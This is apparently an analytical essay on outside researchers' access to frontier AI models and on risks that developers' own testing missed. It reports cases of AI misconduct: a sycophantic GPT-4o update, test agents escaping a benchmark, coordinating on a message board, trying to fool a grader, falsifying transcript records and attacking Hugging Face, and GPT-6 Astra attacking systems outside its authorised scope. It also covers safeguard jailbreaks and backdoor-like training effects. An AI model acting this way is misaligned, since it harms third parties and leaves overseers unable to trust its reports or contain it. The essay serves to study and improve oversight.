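| OpenAI's early-access call | Safety and security researchers whom OpenAI picked; applications closed in January 2025 | Models before release | Weights |
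| Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program | People working on AI safety and alignment | API credits for models already on sale | Unreleased models, versions without safeguards |
| National AI Research Resource | Researchers and teachers based in the United States | Computing time, data, some use of commercial models | Weights of closed frontier models |
| Cybersecurity trusted access (OpenAI and Anthropic) | Applicants who pass a check | Fewer blocked requests in security work | Safeguards on other subjects |
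| Trusted access to Mythos 5 for biology | Approved biology researchers | Anthropic's less restricted model | Weights |

Only the early-access call offered outside researchers an unreleased model to test. OpenAI suggested that they build evaluations of dangerous abilities or make controlled demonstrations of serious harm, preferably harm that widely used models could not yet cause. It said this work would supplement, not replace, its formal safety testing. The call was nearly what the proposers want, except that OpenAI chose the participants and the application window closed within weeks.

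The trusted-access schemes leave out scientists who want to measure how well a model does AI research, though their measurements bear on one of the risks that developers say they take most seriously. A company defending its network can ask for fewer restrictions through OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber or Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. A participant in the discussion under Nardo's post named both programs but could not recall an equivalent for the safeguards that limit help with AI research.

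### Restrictions in 2026

Until the spring of 2026, researchers could usually buy access to a leading American company's best model within weeks of its staff getting it. That changed in April, when Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview. NDTV Profit's *Explained* (2026) reported that by June the group with access, Project Glasswing, had grown from roughly 50 organisations to about 200, including the US government. Members were given access to find and fix software flaws. OpenAI also started GPT-5.6 with a limited preview before offering it to academics in July.

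Anthropic launched two versions of the next model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the public. Mythos 5, which had the same underlying model but fewer safeguards, went to selected cybersecurity defenders, infrastructure providers and biology researchers, according to Verdict's *Anthropic suspends Fable 5, Mythos 5 access for foreign nationals*. If a request to Fable 5 seemed to concern cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or copying the model's abilities into another model, the system passed it to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 and told the user.

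Fable 5 would still answer requests about building frontier language models, but Anthropic would make the answers worse without telling the user, by rewriting the prompt, adjusting the model's activations or applying a small amount of extra training. Anthropic disclosed this in the model's 319-page system card, the document that reports its safety testing, and estimated that it would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. Anthropic said it worried that Fable 5 would speed up other developers who had weaker safeguards.

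Hidden safeguards are particularly bad for testing. A researcher measuring Fable 5's skill at machine learning could record a deliberately weakened answer as the model's real ability, and repeating the test wouldn't reveal the mistake. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that critics feared academics would be unable to benchmark the model at all. The 0.03 per cent figure was little comfort, since nobody could tell whether their own work fell inside it. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* describes asking many friends in safety research whether their projects would set off the restriction, and says almost none could work it out.

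The post also gives the best argument for secrecy. People who search for jailbreaks, prompts that get past a model's safeguards, often try thousands of variations and keep the ones that come closest to working. They can tell from a visible refusal that an attempt has failed, but they learn very little from a slightly worse answer. Honest users lose the same information, so they can't report that a safeguard has wrongly caught them, and the company gets less help in correcting it. The post also raises the question of why, if secrecy works so well, Anthropic didn't use it against hackers, who seem more dangerous.

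Anthropic gave way within about a day and made the restriction visible. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that a spokesperson said, "We made the wrong tradeoff." The company warned that users might see more false alarms after the change. This helped testers, who could now exclude the affected answers from their results, but they still could not measure what Fable 5 would have done with those requests without the restriction.

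More than 95 per cent of Fable 5 sessions involved no switch to the weaker model, according to early Anthropic data quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. That figure covers all users, most of whom were not asking about anything dangerous, while people who study dangerous abilities routinely ask about them. One researcher replied to Nardo that cybersecurity safeguards had become "a huge issue" for work on AI control, the study of how to stop untrusted models from doing harm, even with the older Opus 4.8. Another, who does research on strategy, found that Fable 5 blocked requests reasonably often over about five days of reviewing documents and thinking through ideas. These are anecdotes from people who wanted more access, but they come from several kinds of work.

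Not all selected evaluators were exempt from Fable 5's safeguards. A METR employee wrote that working under the safeguards at all times would be "pretty bad" for measuring how well models do AI research. A participant in the same discussion said that Apollo Research had no version of Fable 5 without the strict limits on AI research. OpenAI, by contrast, gave METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards before release. An organisation could therefore have special access to one company's model but only an ordinary customer's access to another's.

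On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order included those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

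The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic answered that weaker models on the market could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the same exploit. The government restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June. Customers around the world regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) described the settlement as a fragile truce.

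A study of Fable 5 that began on launch day would have lost nearly three weeks. It would also have resumed on a different system, because Anthropic had added a filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also blocked more harmless coding requests than before. At the same time, Anthropic opened a programme for security researchers to submit new jailbreaks. The programme lets outsiders test the safeguards but does not give them access to the model without those safeguards.

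Governments were also competing with one another for access. According to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a British minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that Britain's AI Security Institute had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to both Mythos and Fable before release. In September, Mythos 5.1 became the first Anthropic model to go through pre-release testing without the institute. The White House's request later that month reportedly covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and was to last until American officials had tested them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* attributes this to Politico, whose sources said the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director.

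The block was narrower than some headlines implied. The institute had already tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to a letter from its director, Henry de Zoete. It stood to lose time with a model before customers received it, and could presumably still test a model on general sale. But early testing is the institute's main contribution, because a warning is most useful before release.

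On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* noted that he did not name all of them and that ministers had never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that anyone relying on another country's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". If a well-funded institute with voluntary agreements and a minister to lobby for it can lose access in a few weeks, a university group in Lagos or São Paulo has even less to rely on.

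### How far behind outsiders are

Nardo argues that delays did not matter much before Mythos, because successive models were so similar in ability that using an older one for a few weeks was only a small handicap. Mythos made the delays harder to dismiss. Unlike METR in early 2026, most outsiders can't compare internal models with public ones directly, so they have to rely on release dates and the scores companies publish.

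The public got Fable 5 about two months after the selected organisations got Mythos Preview in April. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview even earlier. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* put the delay between Anthropic having Mythos and the public getting it at "4 months and counting". The delay also depends on what the model is used for. A novelist could use Fable 5 on the day approved organisations got Mythos 5, and get practically the same performance. Someone who wanted to test the model's hacking ability was still waiting for access after the launch, with no release date set.

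Outsiders can be further behind in capability than the length of their access delay suggests. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, estimates that capability rose as much in two months as it would have in more than eight at the earlier pace. If that is right, a researcher with only the previous model was missing more than eight months' worth of progress after two months.

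This estimate draws on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score for each model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes the original. According to an online note titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic built its own version with hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's. The difference between a public model's score on one index and an internal model's score on the other is therefore not a valid measure of the gap between the models.

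Anthropic also made a mistake in the version it published with Mythos Preview. It gave the fixed score of 130 to the later of two models called Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whereas Epoch gives that score to the original. AB Statistical Consulting's *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* describes the error, which Anthropic corrected when it released Opus 4.7. Such an error changes the scores by shifting or stretching the whole scale. It should leave the claim of "eight months in two" roughly intact, because that claim compares two rates of progress and a stretch affects both equally. A bigger weakness is that outsiders can't check most of the benchmarks.

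AB Statistical Consulting also used the index to predict each model's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes with a given rate of success. For tasks that the model completes 80 per cent of the time, the prediction was 2.6 hours for Opus 4.7, which ordinary customers could use, and 5.5 hours for Mythos Preview. That is a factor of 2.1, or slightly more than one doubling. *Over eight months of progress in two* puts the doubling time for this measure at three to four months since 2024, or about six and a half months over a longer period. The gap therefore comes to between three and seven months:

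log₂(5.5 ÷ 2.6) ≈ 1.08 doublings, and 1.08 × 3 ≈ 3.2 months, while 1.08 × 6.5 ≈ 7.0 months.

This agrees fairly well with Nardo's guess of three to six months, but it is a rough figure for one company at one moment, based on predicted rather than measured time horizons. It also compares a public model with one that selected outsiders already had, and Anthropic may have had a better model internally.

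Nardo's forecast that insiders will pull further ahead as progress speeds up relies on a model from the AI Futures project. In that model's June 2028, the best internal AI makes software research 2.8 times as fast, and an AI three months older makes it about twice as fast. By February 2029, they make it 84 and 9 times as fast, so the insiders' advantage from the same three-month delay grows from about 1.4-fold to more than ninefold. Nardo thinks these figures overstate the gap, since outsiders will mostly do work that AI speeds up less than software research. The gap also matters more for using AI models than for studying them. For example, a psychologist testing the chatbots that teenagers talk to needs the public model.

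*Beware delaying public deployment* argues that holding a model back from the public until it passes its tests is risky unless the company also delays development and its own internal use. Otherwise, staff keep working with a model that outsiders have not examined, and may use it to build the next one. In late June, Nardo gave perhaps a 10 per cent chance that the Mythos generation would be the last one that anyone could buy.

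Open-weight models trail the best models, but estimates of the gap vary. In October 2025 Epoch used its capabilities index to estimate an average lag of about three months. The Stimson Center puts the lag at six to nine months, and individual tests can show a larger gap. A commenter on *How far behind are open models* pointed out that in November 2025 METR measured the open model Kimi K2 at about the level of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released nine months earlier. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, Kimi K2.5 from January 2026 still scored below xAI's Grok 4 from July 2025. An index that averages many benchmarks can hide weaknesses like these, so researchers should check the lag for the particular ability they want to study.

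If public models trail internal ones by three to seven months, and open models trail public ones by another three to nine, then by this crude estimate an independent researcher using open weights is six to sixteen months behind the company's staff. That delay need not ruin her project. When Anthropic checked the Amazon report that led to Fable 5's suspension, Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws and wrote the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in showing that Fable 5 was unexceptional, but outsiders with the Amazon report could repeat the comparison on their own computers.

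## Risks that developers' own testing has missed

How much these delays matter depends on what is left for outsiders to find. Premise 1 is that developers and the evaluators they choose miss some risks.

A risk can go unreported because the developer never tested for it, tested for it but didn't detect it, or found it and didn't disclose it. People whose concerns and backgrounds differ from the developer's are more likely to think of risks it never tested for. Detecting risks that the developer's tests missed takes better tests and sometimes deeper access, such as the fine-tuning that brought out the sandbagging models' hidden abilities. For undisclosed risks, rules are needed that make companies publish what they know, since outside testers might rediscover these risks but would take longer than the company would to report them.

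A developer's testing has missed a risk if the developer didn't test for it or if the tests failed to detect it. A risk that the developer found but didn't report was not missed. It is often hard for outsiders to tell which of the three happened, because the developer's published report doesn't mention the problem in any of them.

### What developers report and what they study

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) collected 186 reports that developers issued when releasing a model, and 248 later sources, 211 of them entirely from third parties. They looked for evaluations of seven social effects and scored the detail of each from 0 to 3. A report scored 0 if it didn't mention an effect, 1 for a vague assurance, 2 for a result with little explanation, and 3 for a result that readers could properly interpret. Developers' own reports averaged 0.77 and third-party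 evaluations averaged 2.64. Third parties gave more detail on all seven effects.

These are the average scores for the release reports of five developers:

| | Google | Meta | DeepSeek | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bias and stereotypes** | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.47 | 1.22 |
| **Sensitive content** | 2.0 | 1.75 | 1.2 | 1.29 | 1.33 |
| **Unequal performance across groups** | 1.33 | 0.75 | 0.6 | 1.18 | 0.67 |
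| **Environmental cost** | 1.13 | 2.75 | 0.4 | 0.29 | 0.0 |
| **Privacy** | 1.27 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.47 | 0.11 |
| **Financial cost** | 0.67 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| **Working conditions of data workers and moderators** | 0.67 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.24 | 0.0 |

The gap between 0.77 and 2.64 probably overstates outsiders' diligence. Reuel and colleagues found the third-party work by searching for evaluations of these effects, and included only peer-reviewed papers and public leaderboards. The sample therefore leaves out a university group that never tested a model for bias, while a developer that never did so is included with a score of 0.

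The scores also measure what developers publish, which may be less than they test. Reuel and colleagues left out the joint reports with METR, Apollo Research and UK AISI because those cover subjects, such as biosecurity, outside the seven effects. Their results therefore can't show whether developers miss dangerous abilities.

To find out why the reports were so thin, the researchers interviewed ten people who work for companies and non-profits that build models. One said that companies report nothing about environmental impact because they don't want to look bad, which would make it an undisclosed risk. Another said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us", which would leave some risks untested. Ten interviews can't establish how common either problem is, but the second remark is fairly direct evidence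 for premise 1 because it concerns which tests companies run, not just which ones they publish.

Reuel and colleagues also found that reporting on environmental impact and bias had declined. The average score for environmental reporting fell from 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for those released three years later, though the earlier figure covers only four models. The trend in bias reporting is less clear, because its average score rose from 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.09 in the next.

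Access to a model would not close all of these gaps. Nobody can work out from a chatbot's answers, or even its weights, what the company paid the people who labelled its training data. Only about 8 per cent of release reports mentioned such labour, and third parties hardly covered it either.

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability from January 2020 to March 2025, 383 from five large companies and 795 from six American universities. They sorted the papers by topic with the help of an AI model and searched titles and abstracts for high-stakes subjects, including persuasion, misinformation, medical and financial uses, false statements by models, and copyright. Only 4 per cent of the corporate papers dealt with any of these subjects. The companies focused increasingly on aligning and testing models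 before release, and had largely left research on bias to the universities.

But only 6 per cent of the academic papers dealt with those subjects, which weakens the case that outsiders would fill the gap. Academics could have studied persuasion or bad medical advice with an ordinary chatbot account, and few did. Strauss and colleagues think the obstacle is data, because only the companies can see how people use their products, what goes wrong and which safety incidents follow. If that is right, outsiders need usage records at least as much as they need access to the model. The percentages for both groups may be too low, because a keyword search misses papers that use other words.

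### The GPT-4o update

ChatGPT showed a problem of the kind Strauss and colleagues had in mind a month after their sample ends. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model available in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning overly agreeable. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger, which it supplied.

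OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The update had done well on automated tests, but none of OpenAI's pre-launch tests measured sycophancy. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. Some of the experts who try out each new model by hand said that this one felt slightly off. The small number of users who had been given the update seemed to like it, and OpenAI trusted their reaction over the experts' unease.

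OpenAI's own experts were the first to suspect a problem with the model's behavior, and members of the public confirmed it through the ordinary chat interface. OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday, could see the problem by Sunday, and began withdrawing the update on Monday.

The model's flattery was mainly a risk that OpenAI had not tested for, but the company also had a warning and overruled it. More testers would not have helped if OpenAI had overruled them too. The trial users' ratings are another reason not to rely only on having more testers. OpenAI judged these users' reactions partly by whether they gave answers a thumbs up, which flattering answers are likely to get. It had also begun to use such ratings in training, which probably made the flattery worse.

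Researchers with a test for sycophancy and a few days' access would probably have caught the problem, since it showed up in ordinary conversation. But their access would have had to cover minor updates as well as major launches. OpenAI thought the change was fairly subtle and did not announce it beforehand. It reserved outside red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, for frontier models and risky new products.

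### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that autonomous AI agents had broken into its systems. OpenAI only later confirmed that the agents had escaped from one of its own tests, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Hugging Face therefore reported the problem first, and it needed no special access to the models to do so.

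Three outside researchers then spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety group. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), drew on about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents did and thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another.

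On 8 July OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and others on different models, including one OpenAI used only internally. Each agent was supposed to work alone. Mistakes in the benchmark made some of the tasks impossible, and many of the agents given one looked for a way to cheat. In the process they discovered other agents and set up a message board. About 1,200 agents used it, and about 700 of those took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

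Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly interested in how the program that scored them worked, and less in stealing the answers. The agents expected this program to read their transcripts and disqualify cheats, so they worked hard to fool it. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never built that check. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, agents had falsified small parts of the record, which matters to anyone who tests models by reading transcripts.

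OpenAI apparently had no test for what the agents would do if they could communicate. This risk came to light during a test of how well they could hack. There may have been earlier signs. OpenAI asked the investigators to cover the period from 26 June because it included precursor activity, and it has described earlier incidents during training, which the investigation did not cover. If OpenAI's staff noticed any of this at the time, the company also failed to act on a warning, as it had with GPT-4o.

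In the six days, the investigators documented in detail what the agents did but left open much about why they did it. There was so much material that the investigators relied on AI agents to read most of it, and those agents were often unreliable. The investigators thought one term on the message board was the name of a project phase, and learned only on their third visit that it was the name of an agent. According to The Decoder, METR has since called for outside investigations to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the bad behaviour, and acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

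Giving a thousand universities API access to GPT-5.6 Sol would probably not have exposed this risk in advance. One of the models was not available outside OpenAI, and the trouble came from many agents meeting inside the company's own systems. Outsiders could see one of the ingredients, however. On 21 July UK AISI announced that it had found models cheating in all of its own tests of hacking ability. (The institute could not always contain its agents either: AISI's *Incident Report* discloses that some of them took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.)

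### GPT-6 Astra

UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release in September 2026, with the filters that normally block hacking switched off. In 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack on targets outside the scope of its task. Such an attack plants harmful code in software that other people rely on. GPT-5.6 Sol completed the attack in 6.3 per cent of runs and the older GPT-5.5 in none, Help Net Security reported.

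OpenAI had tested for much the same thing, with more reassuring results. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra was better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol did.

Both results can be correct. Suppose only one coding task in 10,000 resembles the hacking problems the institute set. OpenAI's 54,000 tasks would then include about five of them. At the institute's rates, Astra would misbehave in one or two of those five and Sol probably in none, a difference too small to notice among the flags from the other tasks. Astra could therefore be better behaved on average and much worse in one unusual but dangerous situation. OpenAI's testing would have missed this risk because it covered the behaviour but apparently not the situation that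 triggers it.

OpenAI disclosed the institute's results in the system card. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post by the software-security company Socket, notes this but complains that the launch announcement omitted them. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

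The 29.2 per cent figure does not predict how often Astra would attack anyone in ordinary use, since customers get the model with its filters on. The institute's main reservation was that Astra might have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. The instructions were also somewhat ambiguous. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated that as permission. But when the institute rewrote the instructions to state exactly which systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally attacked systems outside that scope.

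This case supports premise 1 less than it might seem to, because an evaluator to which OpenAI had given access found the risk before release. The evaluator needed early access and a version with the filters off, neither of which ordinary customers have. The case is better evidence for keeping a capable institute involved than for giving access to researchers at large. The GPT-4o and Hugging Face cases fit the premise more closely, because the problems were discovered only after they had reached users or a victim.

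### Why the cases don't give a miss rate

Developers also find serious problems themselves. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its Astra model had "critical" hacking abilities, the top level on the company's own scale. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that this conclusion came from internal evaluations. OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that didn't meet its stricter security rules, and said government agencies and selected safety organisations would test the model's abilities later.

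OpenAI then shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. In September 2026 Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* connects the decision with the kind of behaviour UK AISI had found in Astra. The institute's result may have prompted OpenAI to look harder for that behaviour, though neither account establishes this. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI did start adding sycophancy evaluations to its launch process. A developer that adds tests for faults it missed is less likely to miss them again, so its past misses are an imperfect guide to what its testing misses now.

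GPT-6.1 became news because OpenAI had planned a public release and cancelled it. When a developer finds a fault in March, retrains the model in April and releases it in May, outsiders usually hear nothing. Let D be the number of serious faults that a developer finds and fixes before release, O the number that other people find afterwards, and U the number that nobody has found. Then the share the developer missed is:

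miss rate = (O + U) ÷ (D + O + U)

Lists of public cases include only some of the faults that outsiders found and the developer missed. Suppose there are three such faults. The developer missed half of the known faults if it found three others itself, but only 1 per cent if it found 297. Any faults that nobody has found would raise both figures by an unknown amount.

The missed faults that have been discovered are not typical of all missed faults. Many people could see that GPT-4o was flattering them, and Hugging Face had good reason to investigate a break-in. If a model gave slightly worse medical advice to people who wrote in poor English, individual patients would be unlikely to notice, and the fault might go undetected for years.

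One way to estimate a miss rate is to plant artificial faults and count how many the testers find, as in the auditing games. Another, which ecologists use to count fish, is to compare the results of two separate searches. Suppose a developer and a group of outsiders search the same model separately. The developer finds 40 faults, the outsiders find 20, and 10 are on both lists. The outsiders found a quarter of the faults that the developer found, which suggests that they find about a quarter of all faults. The total would then be about 80, of which the developer missed about half.

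This calculation assumes that the faults the developer finds are no easier for outsiders to find than the rest. But both will tend to find the obvious ones, so their lists will overlap more and the estimated total will be too low. The method also requires outsiders to start testing before the developer fixes anything, and the developer to share a full list of its findings.

### New settings and groups of agents

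Outside testers misjudge models too. UK AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The older GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it finished.

That doesn't mean the models could break into any real company. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the simulated network had no human defenders and none of the cloud services that most organisations use. The institute had also turned off a standard protection that didn't work well in the simulation, and a mistake in setting up the network gave the models a better starting position than intended. But the institute thought that a larger budget, better supporting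 software or a human helper might have improved the results. A test score can therefore overstate what a model would do in the real world in some respects and understate it in others, whoever runs the test.

New kinds of misbehaviour are harder still to anticipate. UK AISI said that information from earlier incidents was valuable in assessing Astra, but that testers also need to spot failures no previous model has shown. It called this an urgent and open technical question. More testers might try more settings, but they could still miss the one in which a failure appears.

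An accurate test of a single agent can also give little idea of the risk from a group. Suppose a tester finds that one agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking out of its test environment. If a company runs 1,200 such agents that can't communicate, it should expect about one to break out, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70 per cent. If the agents can communicate, the first to break out can tell all the others how it did it, so there is something like a 70 per cent chance that all 1,200 get out.

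Besides passing on tips, some of the Hugging Face agents risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments, because the results would help the rest. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and the recipients often passed parts of the work to others. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the group reached milestones that no agent could have reached alone. Catching such behaviour before release requires running many agents together for days, which few outsiders could afford. Wijk and colleagues used roughly $400,000 of API credits, which OpenAI provided free, to investigate this one incident.

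## New testing methods from outside researchers

OpenAI added tests for sycophancy only after users had run into the problem. Premise 2 is that outside researchers can devise such tests themselves, and premise 3 is that lack of access stops them from devising more.

A testing method counts as new here if other people can reuse it and it either measures something nobody had measured before or measures something familiar by a new procedure. Amazon's researchers found a new failure when they got past Fable 5's safeguards, but testers have looked for jailbreaks for years, so the method wasn't new. Writing more exam questions wouldn't count either, even if they were very hard.

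Four methods from 2024 and 2025 meet this standard fairly clearly, though they have held up unevenly since.

### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues, from the non-profit Truthful AI, several universities and other organisations, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. They used the fine-tuning API that OpenAI sold to ordinary customers. Then they asked the model about subjects unrelated to programming. Schreiber and Goldstein recount in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) that the model sometimes expressed a willingness to kill people or a wish to take over the world. A copy trained on secure code did not. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

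Researchers already knew that fine-tuning can make a model refuse less. Betley and colleagues measured how far training on one narrow task changes a model's behaviour on others. Other testers can easily reuse their procedure, which is to train one copy of a model on bad examples and another on matching good ones, ask both the same unrelated questions, and compare the answers. Any general damage from fine-tuning should appear in both copies, so the difference between them comes from the bad examples.

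Within four months, OpenAI's own researchers had taken up the method. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. In every field, this made the model give misaligned answers to unrelated questions. After training on bad advice about cars, it suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked how to make money quickly.

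Wang and colleagues also used access that outsiders didn't have. They got the same effect in a helpful-only GPT-4o, and in the reasoning model o3-mini when they rewarded it for wrong answers. To find the cause, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a program that splits a model's activations into separate features, on part of GPT-4o's training data. They narrowed 2.1 million features down to the ten that most strongly controlled the misalignment. Turning up the most important one, which they called a "toxic persona", made the ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down suppressed the misalignment in the fine-tuned copies. They could sometimes detect misalignment from this feature before it appeared in the model's answers, so they proposed using such features as an early warning during training. They also found that training on 200 harmless examples was enough to remove the misalignment caused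 by insecure code.

The original test had weaknesses, however. Betley and colleagues had picked their eight main questions because the answers were interesting. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that on 48 questions Betley's team had fixed in advance, 6 per cent of answers were misaligned, compared with 20 per cent on the main eight.

The usual scoring rule is also open to doubt. It counts an answer as misaligned if an AI judge gives it less than 30 out of 100 for alignment and more than 50 for coherence. *Position* (2026) applies this rule and reports that 5.9 per cent of answers were misaligned after training on harmless aesthetic preferences, and 4.5 per cent after training on harmless scatological ones. An earlier study had found 4.0 per cent after training on insecure code. Either harmless training also makes models slightly misaligned, or the rule counts merely odd answers as misaligned.

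Claims about curing the problem have needed correction too. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) misaligned an open model with risky financial advice, then seemed to cure it with only 40 good examples. The model also resisted a second attempt to misalign it. But their good answers were much longer than their bad ones, and when they made the lengths similar, they could misalign the model again.

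*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) applies these lessons by turning the method into a benchmark that covers eight kinds of misbehaviour, pairs each harmful training set with a harmless one, and reports changes in ability, coherence and refusals separately. The first version of the method exaggerated the size of the effect, but other researchers could find and fix its faults because they could run the procedure themselves.

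### Subliminal learning

Companies often make a small, cheap model by training it to imitate the answers of a larger one, a technique called distillation. In July 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that this can pass on traits even when the answers contain no mention of them, an effect they called subliminal learning.

To test whether one model can pass a preference to another through lists of numbers, a researcher tells a "teacher" model that it loves owls, for example, and asks it to continue such lists. She removes anything that refers to owls, then fine-tunes a "student", which starts as a copy of the same original model, on the remaining lists. She fine-tunes a control student on lists that the model wrote without the instruction about owls. She then asks both students to name their favourite animal. If the first student names owls much more often than the control does, the preference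 has passed through the numbers.

Not all of the researchers were outsiders. Cloud and Minh Le were in Anthropic's fellowship programme and Samuel Marks worked at Anthropic, while Betley, Owain Evans and others came from Truthful AI and elsewhere. Their main experiments used OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which they fine-tuned through the public API, so the Anthropic researchers used it as ordinary customers.

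Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), at the University of Zurich, have since repeated part of the work in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. They trained each student model on 10,000 number lists, five times with different random seeds. They confirmed the effect for animals and found a stronger one for politicians. When a student version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B was trained on numbers from a teacher model that favoured Donald Trump, it named him in about 78 per cent of its answers, compared with about 0.06 per cent for the control version.

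A simple classifier scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing, when it tried to separate number lists produced by a teacher model with a preference for pandas from ordinary lists. Anyone checking the training data for signs of that preference would probably have approved it.

The effect was weaker in Google's Gemma3-4B than in Qwen, and almost absent in the French model Ministral 8B. Students sometimes moved away from the teacher's preference. After training on lists from a teacher that preferred elephants, Qwen named elephants less often than the control did. Van der Weijden and colleagues expected shorter numbers to carry less of the preference because they leave less room for a hidden signal, but one-digit numbers carried more of it than three-digit ones.

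*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), from the University of Chicago, casts more doubt on how much the effect matters. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones, whose number depends on a setting called the rank. In these experiments, subliminal learning was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned all the weights. It could also disappear when they left out a standard opening instruction that the student model had seen in training.

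This explanation is hard to reconcile with the original result if OpenAI's service trains all of a model's weights, as *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) states. Customers can't see what the service does, so outside researchers can't easily settle the disagreement. Researchers with open weights could vary the rank, which is how the Chicago team found the pattern.

### Model equality testing

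Many companies sell access to the same open-weight model. A company can save money by quantising the weights (storing them less precisely) and may not tell its customers. A researcher who believes she is testing Meta's Llama may then be testing a slightly altered version. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a way to detect such changes from the model's answers alone.

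All three worked at Stanford University. Liang also co-founded Together AI, which was one of the companies they audited and passed every test. They disclosed this and said they had not shown the research to any of the companies before publishing it.

Their test compares two sets of answers to the same prompts, one from a trusted copy of the model and one from the API. The obvious approach is to count identical answers, but two answers of 50 tokens hardly ever match exactly. Gao and colleagues instead line up each pair of answers and count the positions at which they have the same token. For every prompt they compute:

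difference = (average matches between two trusted answers) + (average matches between two API answers) − 2 × (average matches between a trusted answer and an API answer)

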